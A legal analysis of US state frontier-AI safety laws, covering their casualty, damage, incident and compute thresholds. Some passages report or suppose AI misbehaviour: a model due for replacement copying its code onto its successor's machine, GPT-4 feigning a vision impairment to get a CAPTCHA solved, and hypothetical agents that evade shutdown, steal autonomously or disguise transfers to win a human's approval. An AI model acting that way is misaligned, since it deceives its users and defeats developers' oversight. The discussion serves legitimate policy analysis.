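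The committee's synopsis also describes the exemption more broadly than the enacted text supports, as covering "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity". On that description, an attack that destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment and also reduced the owner's market value by $10 billion might be exempt. Under the enacted sentence, the $10 billion is not counted, but the $1.2 billion still exceeds the threshold.

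The exemption may even help the case for counting other financial losses. If a fall in value could never be "damage to, or loss of, property", the law would not need to exclude falls in the value of equity. Someone could therefore argue that a fall in the price of cryptocurrency or bonds, which are debt, does count. However, a court would know that lawyers often add exclusions to be safe.

### Three real losses

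The three events below were among the most expensive computer failures and crimes of 2024 and 2025. People caused all of them, but suppose a frontier model had, through conduct on the law's list. That assumption is a stretch for the CrowdStrike outage, which resulted from an honest mistake. The remaining question is whether the losses exceed $1 billion.

On February 21, 2025, hackers took control of a digital wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and emptied it. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw a routine transaction and signed it. The FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at about $1.5 billion.

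Nearly all of that counts, because cryptocurrency is intangible property and theft is on the list. The only real difficulty is which day's price to use. The hackers stole a little over 500,000 tokens of ether and close equivalents when ether traded at around $2,800. By the second week of April it was near $1,550, and the same tokens were worth about $800 million. A court would most likely use the price on the day of the theft, as courts often do with stolen goods, but the statute has no rule on this.

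After the theft, Bybit's customers rushed to withdraw several billion dollars, but this was not a loss, since the money was theirs. The price of ether fell by around 4 percent that day. All the ether in existence was worth more than $300 billion, so its holders lost over $12 billion on paper. Ether isn't equity, and the exemption doesn't mention it. If price falls counted, any theft that frightened the market would legally be a catastrophe, however little the thieves took. That seems a good reason for a court to hold that a fall in an asset's price doesn't damage the asset.

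On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care companies and banks bore more than half of those losses.

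That estimate is over five times the $1 billion threshold, but most of it may not count. The machines had no lasting damage, though a technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Repairs would reach $1 billion if they averaged about $118 for each of the 8.5 million machines. That figure is plausible for a large company that sent people to thousands of separate sites, but too high for an office where one person fixed 30 machines in an afternoon. Repair costs alone could therefore be above or below the threshold.

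Delta Air Lines, for example, canceled about 7,000 flights. It told investors that the CrowdStrike outage had reduced its revenue by $380 million, mostly through refunds and compensation, and added $170 million in expenses, mostly for customers' costs and crews. Very little of this is property damage in the ordinary sense. It would count only if a court treated Delta's inability to use its own systems as a loss of property and measured that loss by all the financial consequences. CrowdStrike's shareholders lost about $25 billion in under two weeks, according to a lawsuit they filed, but the equity exemption excludes all of that loss.

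In February 2024 a ransomware gang locked the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that processes a large share of American medical claims. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and doctors went weeks without being paid. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. It later put the total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, with roughly $2.2 billion for its direct response and $900 million for disruption to its business.

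The ransom and the cost of rebuilding the systems both count. But the $2.2 billion also includes extra medical bills, which aren't property damage. UnitedHealth paid them because it suspended some of its usual checks on care while the systems were down. Outsiders can't tell from the published totals whether restoration alone cost more than $1 billion. The records of about 190 million people were also exposed, and no one has a good way to put a dollar value on that. UnitedHealth also lent about $9 billion to clinics and hospitals that couldn't get paid, but repaid loans aren't losses.

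| Event | Published figure | Counts | Open to argument | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | About $1.5 billion (FBI) | The stolen tokens | Falls in the price of other people's ether | Customers' withdrawals |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 (Parametrix) | Cost of getting machines running | Refunds, canceled flights, lost sales | About $25 billion in CrowdStrike's market value |
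| Change Healthcare | About $3.1 billion for 2024 (UnitedHealth) | Ransom; cost of rebuilding systems | Lost business; leaked records | Extra medical bills; loans to clinics |

The Bybit theft has the smallest published figure of the three but is the only one that clearly qualifies. A developer estimating in advance what a cyberattack might cost would find published totals like these, which don't separate costs the way the definition requires.

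An attack like the one on Change Healthcare could also meet the casualty threshold. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That total covers many attacks, so no single one would have come close to the threshold. Like the cancer deaths above, it is a statistical estimate, and its range extends from below 50 to above 50.

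### Two older thresholds

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has had a dollar threshold for decades. Victims can sue under it over financial loss only if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. Deliberately damaging a computer is generally a lesser crime if the loss is below that amount.

For years the Act set a dollar threshold for loss without defining loss. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a former employee broke into an internet provider's computers and deleted databases. Most of the claimed loss was the time that salaried staff spent on repairs. He argued that the repairs cost the company nothing, since it would have paid the staff anyway. The appeals court disagreed and counted their hours toward the loss.

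Congress defined "loss" the next year as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding and of restoring the system to its earlier condition. The definition also covers lost revenue and other consequential damages, but only if they came from an "interruption of service". This condition can exclude large losses. In *Nexans Wires v. Sark-USA* (2006), a company claimed that a competitor had taken its data and cost it $10 million in profits. An appeals court refused to count any of the lost profits because the company's computers had never stopped working.

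The litigation has therefore mostly been about which losses count toward the $5,000, and rarely about the amount itself. Under that definition, the CrowdStrike losses would be easy to classify because they came from an interruption of service. The definition was available when SB 53 was drafted, but the law doesn't use it. The drafters might have wanted a narrower rule or might not have considered the question, and the text doesn't show which. Courts will also have very few cases in which to settle what counts under SB 53, because billion-dollar incidents are rare and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

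Nuclear law has a threshold much more like those in the AI laws. Since 1966, federal law has had a category called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If an accident qualifies, the company that runs the plant loses most of its usual defenses, and injured people don't have to prove negligence. The statute requires only a "substantial" release of radioactive material and "substantial" damages away from the site. Federal regulations set the numbers for these two criteria in 10 CFR 140.84 and 140.85, and an accident has to meet both.

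Section 140.84 concerns the release. It can be met if anyone off the site could have received a dose above a listed level, such as 20 rem (0.2 sieverts) to the whole body. Section 140.85 concerns the damage, and any one of these is enough:

- Five or more people off the site die or go to hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of injury.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together at least $5 million.
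- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The regulation then lists what "damage" includes: the cost of putting property back into use, the loss of its use, its value if it can't be restored, and money spent on protective measures such as evacuation. The regulation therefore covers the time limit, the test for a serious injury and the treatment of lost use, all of which the AI laws leave open. It also deals sensibly with the 12,000 people exposed to radiation, because its first part uses the dose, which can be measured before any cancers appear.

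The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rarely applied its criteria for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and it has never declared one. In 1980 it decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, didn't qualify because the releases were too small. Although the regulation is detailed, the decision still rests with the Commission. By statute, its finding is final and no court can review it.

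The nuclear threshold is much lower than the one in the AI laws, even though it carries much greater legal consequences. Five hospitalizations can contribute to a power company losing its legal defenses, while SB 53 requires a report only at 51 casualties.

### Is the number arbitrary?

The threshold of 50 is arbitrary in one sense. The drafting history gives no reason for choosing that number, and a company that had to report 51 injuries might fairly ask why a rival did not have to report 50.

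The usual reply is that a line must fall somewhere. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic version of this argument in a 1928 dissent. Day turns into night by degrees, he argued, but if the law needs to treat them differently, somebody has to pick a moment. He thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Courts reviewing economic regulation now largely follow this approach, so a developer is very unlikely to get a threshold struck down for being 50 rather than 40.

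Holmes's argument is a good defense of having a numerical threshold, but it would apply equally well to 5 or 500, so it is a weaker defense of this particular number. Knowing a threshold's purpose helps in choosing the number, and here the same figure serves two quite different purposes.

One purpose of a casualty threshold is to tell developers which risks to assess. A threshold of 50 works for this, as would 30 or 100, because nobody can predict to within a factor of two how many people a future attack would hurt. If a developer thinks its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the plausible outcomes range from a few victims to thousands, so the exact threshold hardly affects the assessment.

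The thresholds also determine which incidents developers must report to the state, and for this purpose a lower number looks better. A report takes a company's staff some days to prepare. If a frontier model helped someone poison 30 people, it would be a major event in the history of the technology, and the state would want to know about it quickly. Under SB 53, those injuries alone would not require the developer to report the attack, even though one injury is enough to require a report when a developer loses control of a model.

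A low casualty threshold would also be unlikely to overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with reports, because the listed conduct already excludes ordinary accidents and most ordinary crime. But with a low dollar threshold, such as $1 million, the state could receive a report for every sizable online theft that a model carried out by itself.

The worse problem is that the line is less clear than it looks. Depending on the definitions, the outbreak could come to 50 people or 65, and the Change Healthcare attack could be well over the threshold or under it. Holmes assumed that people can tell which side of the legislature's line they are on. A few sentences defining "serious injury" and "damage" would help them do that more than any change to the figures.

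Inflation will also reduce the real value of SB 53's fixed $1 billion threshold, as it has for older thresholds. The hacking law's $5,000 dates from 1996 and now buys about half of what it did then. The nuclear figures date from 1968, when $5 million was worth about nine times what it is today. The federal government's list of billion-dollar weather disasters avoided this problem by adjusting past losses for inflation.

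## Which events count: one incident and the listed conduct

Whether an event meets a casualty or damage threshold depends on which victims and losses are added together. The laws in California, New York and Illinois count only harm that arises from "a single incident", and none of them defines the phrase. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 has twelve definitions, including one for "property", but none for "incident", "cyberattack" or "expert-level".

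Sometimes it is obvious whether several attacks count as one incident. In the 1995 Tokyo attack, five cult members released sarin on five subway trains at about the same time. On the strictest count of serious injuries, probably no single train would have reached 51 victims, but a court would surely count the victims on all five trains together, because the men were carrying out one plan on one morning. The same cult had released sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier, killing eight people. Hardly anyone would call the two attacks a single incident, although the same group used the same weapon.

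Many plausible AI disasters would fall somewhere in between. Here are three, all involving a frontier model that acts without a human directing it:

- A gang uses a model to attack 30 companies with ransomware over the course of a year. Each attack does $50 million in damage, for a total of $1.5 billion.
- A model finds a flaw in popular file-transfer software and exploits it at 400 companies over three weeks. Each loses $3 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.
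- Five hundred copies of one agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cooperate on a single night and steal $2.5 million each from different banks, for a total of $1.25 billion.

Every total is above $1 billion, but no single company or bank loses anything close to that.

### The broader wording that California dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The ransomware gang would easily have met that test. By September, the legislature had removed everything but "single incident". California courts often treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that the legislature did not want what those words covered, so this history weakens the argument for adding the 30 attacks together.

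SB 1047 changed too. An earlier version covered damage from cyberattacks "occurring either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The final text that the California Legislature passed refers instead to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. That would have covered the gang if its victims were, for example, hospitals and power companies. The parts of the definition on weapons and on crimes by unsupervised models didn't limit the number of incidents.

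New York's first RAISE Act was broader still. It counted deaths, injuries and damage that resulted from a developer's "use, storage, or release of a frontier model", with no limit on the time span or the number of events. If a model had materially enabled poison attacks that killed ten people a year, the total would have reached the act's threshold of 100 after ten years.

There is a good argument for the narrower wording, because without it a widely used model could meet the threshold mostly through its number of users. The FBI counted about $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024. If one model by itself stole about 6 percent of that amount in many thousands of small thefts, the total would be about $1 billion, though nobody would think of the thefts as one catastrophe. The drawback of the narrower wording is that a state might want to hear about a model that commits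 thousands of thefts even more than about a model that commits a single large theft.

### How courts count occurrences in insurance cases

Courts have often had to decide whether losses came from one event or several, because insurance policies often set a limit or deductible for each "occurrence". The best-known case concerned the World Trade Center. A group led by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the complex in July 2001 and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. On September 11, two planes hit the two towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to twice that if they were two.

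The insurers had not finished the paperwork, and they had not all agreed to the same terms. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause or to one series of similar causes". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attacks were clearly one occurrence under that definition. Another form did not define the term, and the court left its meaning to a jury. In 2004 one jury found that most of the insurers before it had agreed to the first form. A second jury decided that the two plane crashes were two occurrences for nine insurers not bound by that form. Silverstein's group could therefore collect at most about $4.6 billion.

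When an insurance policy does not clearly define an occurrence, courts fall back on general tests that differ by state. New York looks at the event that caused the loss. In *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance Co.* (1959), heavy rain broke through two walls protecting neighboring buildings. The walls failed about 50 minutes apart, and the state's highest court counted two accidents. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), the same court treated each worker's exposure to asbestos as a separate occurrence. It considered how close the events were in time and place, and whether they belonged to one unbroken chain of causes.

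Under California law, courts look further back, to the underlying cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a company had lost diesel fuel in about 650 thefts, each too small to exceed the deductible. An appeals court held that the thefts could count as one occurrence if they were all part of one organized scheme. In *Chemstar v. Liberty Mutual* (1994), a federal court applying California law held that damage from defective plaster in 28 houses was one occurrence, because it all came from the manufacturer's failure to warn its customers.

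### Applying the tests to the three attacks

The table adds a fourth case, in which copies of the same agent work for 1,000 different companies. The copies steal about $1.2 million each, on various days and without communicating.

| Attack | New York insurance test | California insurance test | Most likely reading of "single incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gang, 30 ransomware attacks in a year | 30 | One, if they were one scheme | 30 |
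| One flaw, 400 companies, three weeks | Arguable | One | Probably one |
| 500 copies cooperating on one night | Probably one | One | One |
| 1,000 copies stealing independently | 1,000 | Arguable | 1,000 |

The last column mostly follows New York's approach, even for California's law. If a court looked for the underlying cause, as California courts do in insurance cases, it would be hard to know where to stop, because every harm a model causes can be traced back to the developer's decision to release it. On the reasoning in *Chemstar*, a court could treat weak safeguards as the one cause of attacks by 30 unrelated gangs and count all 30 attacks as a single incident, which would leave the word "single" with almost no effect.

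New York's factors are more useful. The software flaw is a close case because the attacks were spread over three weeks, but one model carried them out as one continuous operation. If the model had published the flaw and other criminals had used it, their decisions would break the chain of causation, and a court would have good reason to count their attacks separately. A computer worm that spreads by itself is an easier case because all the damage follows from one release. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. Thousands of businesses lost money, and a White House adviser later put the damage at about $10 billion.

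A second problem is whether the 500 cooperating copies count as "a frontier model". SB 1047 expressly covered unmodified copies, but SB 53 doesn't mention them. Still, the copies have identical weights, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it had trained 500 different models. California's general rule that singular words in its statutes include the plural also supports reading "a frontier model" to include several models. It doesn't support reading "a single incident" to include several incidents, because "single" means one.

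The narrow reading works worst in the fourth case. If 1,000 copies of a model independently start stealing, the model has a serious fault, and it probably has the same fault everywhere else it is running. An incident reporting system should detect exactly this kind of fault. But the thefts would have no common plan, time or place, so treating them as one incident would be a stretch, even though California's courts must read SB 53 liberally.

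Other parts of insurance law don't carry over to these laws. Courts often read an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it, but a statute has no equivalent party. Courts in insurance cases also count occurrences once the losses are known, whereas a developer has to decide within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois, possibly while the attack is still spreading. If the file-transfer losses passed $1 billion on the eighteenth day, the developer would have to judge then whether there had been one incident or 400.

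Legislators could settle much of this with one sentence, and federal law has models. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 disclosure rule defines a cybersecurity incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets federal prosecutors add up losses from "a related course of conduct" against several computers. New York's new office could adopt a similar definition by regulation.

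### Expert-level assistance with weapons

A disaster that is clearly one incident counts only if it also involves one of three kinds of conduct. One is giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The man who attacks the train is the clear case because he has no training, and the model tells him why his first batch failed and how to fix the next one, much as a professional chemist would.

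In a borderline case, a terrorist already has a toxic agent and wants to spray it from a drone. He asks the model to repair the drone's control software without mentioning the agent, and it succeeds. The model has given expert-level programming help, and that help contributed to the release of a chemical weapon. But it gave no expertise about weapons, and it would have given a farmer spraying crops the same answer. The definition doesn't specify what the assistance must be expert in. The better reading is probably that it means expertise about weapons, since otherwise the clause would cover almost any good engineering advice that a terrorist later misused.

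The level of help is also hard to judge when it concerns weapons. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training questioned several chatbots for an hour. The chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them, and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A good biology student could probably have listed the pathogens, but explaining how to make a virus from ordered DNA is closer to what an expert would contribute. A company reviewing a real conversation after an attack would often find both kinds of answer.

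The clause doesn't list ordinary explosives. In 1995 a truck bomb made from fertilizer and fuel killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. A federal jury convicted the bomber of using a "weapon of mass destruction", which in federal law includes bombs. SB 53 doesn't use that term, and a fertilizer bomb kills by blast, so it isn't a chemical weapon in the ordinary sense. If a model gave a bomber expert-level help with an identical attack, the result would fall outside this clause.

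### Crimes without meaningful human oversight

The law also covers a model that commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A clear case is a thief who tells an agent to rob a particular bank and leaves it unsupervised over the weekend, when it breaks in and transfers $1.2 billion.

The thief's choice of target probably doesn't count as human intervention, though a developer might argue that it does. If an initial instruction were enough, the clause would cover only models that started committing crimes unprompted. Most agents act on a goal somebody gave them, so the clause would rarely apply.

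Drafters in both states settled on this wording after trying looser versions. An early version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, covered a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" that would be criminal for a human. The final bill changed this to "limited human oversight". An earlier New York State Senate print of the state's first RAISE Act used "limited human intervention", and the final text has "no meaningful human intervention". SB 53 changed in the same way between July and September 2025. If a criminal checks on his agent once a day and occasionally corrects it, the earlier wording would have covered the attack, but the enacted wording may not, because his oversight is limited but real.

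Summaries tend to lose this distinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* shortens the phrase to "autonomous", and Davis Wright Tremaine shortens it to "unsupervised". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* uses "no human oversight", without the word "meaningful". Under Wiley's wording, a single inattentive click by a human might take an attack outside the law.

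The conduct must be something that would be murder, theft or another listed crime if a human had done it, and most of those crimes depend on a state of mind. If an agent that sets chemotherapy doses makes an error and 60 patients die, a human who made the same honest mistake would be guilty of manslaughter at worst, which isn't on the list. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act included any crime in their states' penal codes that required at least gross negligence, so they might have covered this case.

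Theft requires an intent to keep what was taken, and no court has decided what intent would mean for a language model. A court would probably infer it from actions, as it does with people. It would be more likely to find intent if an agent opened a hidden account and disguised its transfers than if it sent money to the wrong supplier, which looks like a bookkeeping error.

### The person who approves everything

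Many agents ask for permission before they act, which creates the hardest borderline case. Suppose a technician at a payments company asks an agent to find out why some transfers are failing. The agent requests approval for each step. Over two hours, the technician approves 400 requests while talking on the phone, an average of one every 18 seconds. One approval gives the agent access to a bank's systems, and later ones let it move $1.2 billion to an account it opened.

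A developer would argue that the model was supervised, because a human could have stopped it 400 times. The counterargument is that the law requires *meaningful* oversight, and "meaningful" would add nothing if every click counted as oversight.

European data protection law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but companies could easily avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The regulators' 2018 guidelines say oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

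Those ideas would help an American court. It could look at how long the technician had for each request, whether he understood what he was approving, and whether he ever refused one. The agent's logs would show the timing and any refusals fairly well. On the facts above, the approvals look like a token gesture and the theft probably counts. If the technician had read the requests, rejected a dozen and missed the one that mattered, he would still have been supervising, though badly. Most real cases would fall somewhere between these, and reasonable officials could disagree about them.

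Courts have good reason to consider the content of approval requests as well as the number of approvals. Nobody can meaningfully review a request that contains only "run script 14". Because developers often design these requests, a developer could also gain a legal argument by adding a confirmation box that makes nobody safer.

The clause doesn't apply if a criminal reads a request to lock a hospital's computers and approves it because that is what he wants, since a human is then directing the attack. If he approves every request without reading it, he is in much the same position as the technician, even though he would be pleased with the result.

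The definition also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a developer's own staff were watching the agent during the theft, the developer could argue that this was meaningful human oversight, but it would then have to explain why its staff let the theft happen.

### Evading control

The last kind of conduct is a model evading the control of its developer or user. This clause doesn't require a crime or the absence of human oversight. A clear case would be a model that copies its weights to an outside server, keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down, and then disables a power grid, causing 60 deaths.

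Test examples in the committee's September analysis help show the clause's limits. In one experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. That looks like evading the developer's control, although it did no harm. In another, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The model tried to get around a website's defenses, but neither its developer nor its user had lost control of it.

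In a hypothetical borderline case, a hospital tells its scheduling agent to stop canceling operations, but a software fault keeps the agent from processing the instruction, and 55 patients die while the cancellations continue. The hospital has lost control of the agent, but "evading" suggests that a model avoids control, not that a message fails to arrive. SB 53's list of reportable incidents separately uses "loss of control", which fits this case much better. One death is enough to require that kind of report, so the developer would have to file one even if the agent did not "evade" control.

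Users often trick models into ignoring a developer's restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. It would be odd to say that a jailbroken model had evaded the developer, since the user got around the restrictions. If jailbreaking counted, the clause would also cover a hacker who jailbreaks a model and then directs it at every step, and the requirement that a cyberattack happen without meaningful oversight would have very little effect.

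The agent that asks for approvals could still meet this clause if it described its transfers as routine tests so that the technician would approve them. That would be evading its user's control, and the theft would count however carefully he read the requests. This matters most when the harm is purely financial, because "loss of control" is reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. When nobody is hurt, a developer must therefore work out whether the model was evading control or malfunctioning.

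## Why the laws draw a line at 10^26 operations

Casualties, damage and conduct matter under these laws only if a frontier model played a part, and the laws define frontier models by the compute used to train them. If the model that helped the man on the train had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the threshold, its developer would not have to report the attack to California, even if it seriously injured 500 people.

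### A stopgap from 2023

The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the federal government about their most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models those were, and until then the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order gave no reason for the number. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

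The main threshold was higher than the computing used to train any model then known. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024. They see the order as aimed at future models, whose dangers would be the hardest to predict.

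The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, which was low enough to cover models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but a company can try to show that its model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. The American state laws have neither option, so the number of operations determines whether a model is covered, regardless of what it can do.

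The law firm Foley wrote that SB 1047's threshold "mirrors" the one in Biden's order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its own definition. The first RAISE Act and SB 53 still adopted the order's temporary figure later that year, and Illinois followed in 2026. None of them copied the order's lower threshold for biological models.

### Why legislators count operations

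Ideally, a law about dangerous models would measure danger, but a developer needs to know its duties before it starts training, when there is no model to test.

A developer can work out in advance how much compute it will use to train a model, because it has to book and pay for the chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or about 10,000 of those chips running for a year, so a company would not do it by accident.

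Compute has also been a reasonably good predictor of what a model can do. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, falls in a regular way as compute rises. These patterns are called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a model that is better at chemistry or programming can do more harm if misused. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

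They still prefer a compute threshold to the alternatives as a first filter. A developer could deliberately score badly on a test to escape regulation, but cutting compute generally makes the model worse. Cloud companies can also count a customer's chip-hours without seeing the model, though that kind of checking remains mostly theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU and the 2023 order relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. California doesn't require developers to publish the figure.

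Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They would use compute to select models for testing, and the test results to determine the safety measures. On that view, the 10^26 threshold suits SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, better than it suited SB 1047. SB 1047's ban on release depended on a model's actual risk, but the bill would also have required a shutdown capability and a yearly audit for every covered model, even one that testing had shown to be harmless.

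### The money conditions

Each of these laws has paired the compute threshold with a spending threshold, largely to protect smaller companies. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Senator Wiener defended SB 1047 this way, arguing that it reached only companies spending more than $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one (adapt it with further training).

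| Text | Money condition | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Computing for the model worth more than $100 million at market prices | Developers that passed 10^26 operations for less |
| RAISE as first signed | More than $100 million for the model, or $5 million if distilled from a frontier model; more than $100 million in total for the developer | Companies that only distill other companies' models, unless they spend over $100 million doing it |
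| SB 53, RAISE as amended and Illinois SB 315 | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates | Labs with large investments but few sales, though only from the heavier duties |

SB 1047's $100 million cost condition could exclude a model that met its compute condition, even though a run of 10^26 operations is bound to be expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost about $70 million, assuming that an Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million if the chip rented for around $2.60 an hour.

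The gap would also have grown as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the bill's effective threshold, the number of operations $100 million buys, would have doubled in about two years without a vote. The inflation adjustments that the law firm blog Inside Global Tech describes would have raised it further. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state agency that was to update the compute figure could not have changed the money figure. The agency therefore could not have brought cheap but dangerous models under the bill by lowering the compute figure, because the money condition would still have excluded them.

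The money condition was also less precise than the number of operations. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* uses average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Using market prices prevented a company with its own data centers from relying on its lower internal costs. But cloud prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, so two honest companies could have valued the same run at $95 million and $105 million.

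Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) sets out the three money figures in New York's first version. Despite the $5 million figure, that version would mostly not have covered small companies that distilled a big model into a cheaper one, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A startup that spent $8 million distilling another company's model would have made a "frontier model" without becoming a "large developer". The $100 million figure was an extra condition that reduced the number of models covered, though Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treats it as an extra way for a model to be covered.

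Revenue is easier to establish, because companies already have to keep accounts. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, which raises it greatly for some developers. When xAI trained its Grok 3 model, it had little revenue of its own, but its owner, Elon Musk, also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was well over $500 million.

The revenue condition is a weaker guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If a lab like that trained a model with 10^27 operations, SB 53 would treat it as a smaller developer, with no duty to write a safety framework and no risk of a fine, while a company that sold a weaker model to millions of people would have all of the duties. The best defense of this is that a company with many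 customers has more ways to cause harm, but that argument is weaker for risks that arise inside the lab, such as theft of the weights.

### Newsom's objection and the California Report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called the choice between regulating by size and regulating by actual risk "key to the debate". He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses.

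Supporters mostly answered a different complaint, that the bill was too burdensome. Wiener stressed how few companies it covered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his line-by-line reply to the veto, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly consisted of having, publishing and following a safety policy. Wiener also said, according to Legal Dive, that the veto left developers of a powerful technology facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

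That last point is the better reply to Newsom. If small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to pass a second law for them, and vetoing the first leaves both large and small models uncovered. His two complaints also have opposite remedies, since lowering the threshold to cover small models would have brought in the startups he wanted to protect and more of the basic uses he thought the bill regulated too heavily.

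Biden's order partly addressed specialized models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this was a good solution. Specialized biology tools take about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many more developers. Data quality also matters much more for those tools, and there is less evidence that their abilities grow steadily with compute. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it would exclude a tool for designing viruses however much compute went into it.

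In June 2025, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It sorts thresholds by whether they measure the company (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including compute), the model's abilities, or its effect on the world (such as its number of users). The report advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare startups could reasonably use company size, but one meant to prevent misuse should use the model's abilities.

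They then list the considerations that California later wrote into SB 53's yearly review: how early a company can know a metric's value, how easily it can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two, whereas a developer knows a model's test results only after training and its number of users only after release.

Outside checking matters because companies may decide for themselves that a law doesn't apply to them. The report's example is New York City's law on hiring software, which left employers to judge whether their tools were covered. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted the required audit, but they couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply. An attorney general would have a similar problem finding out whether a model took 8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

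Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute "should not be used alone". They argue that text and image models use very different amounts of compute, better algorithms get more from each operation, and developers are moving computing from training to everyday use. Compute also doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for. They think thresholds based on dangerous abilities or real-world effects are more promising, but they doubt that today's tests are reliable enough, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it.

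The report also cautions against relying on company size. DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, makes influential models, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 deals with the second problem, since a bank with billions in revenue is covered only if it trains a frontier model. It doesn't deal with small companies that make influential models. The law avoids using compute alone, as the report recommended, but the measure it adds is the company's revenue, and neither measure shows what a model can do.

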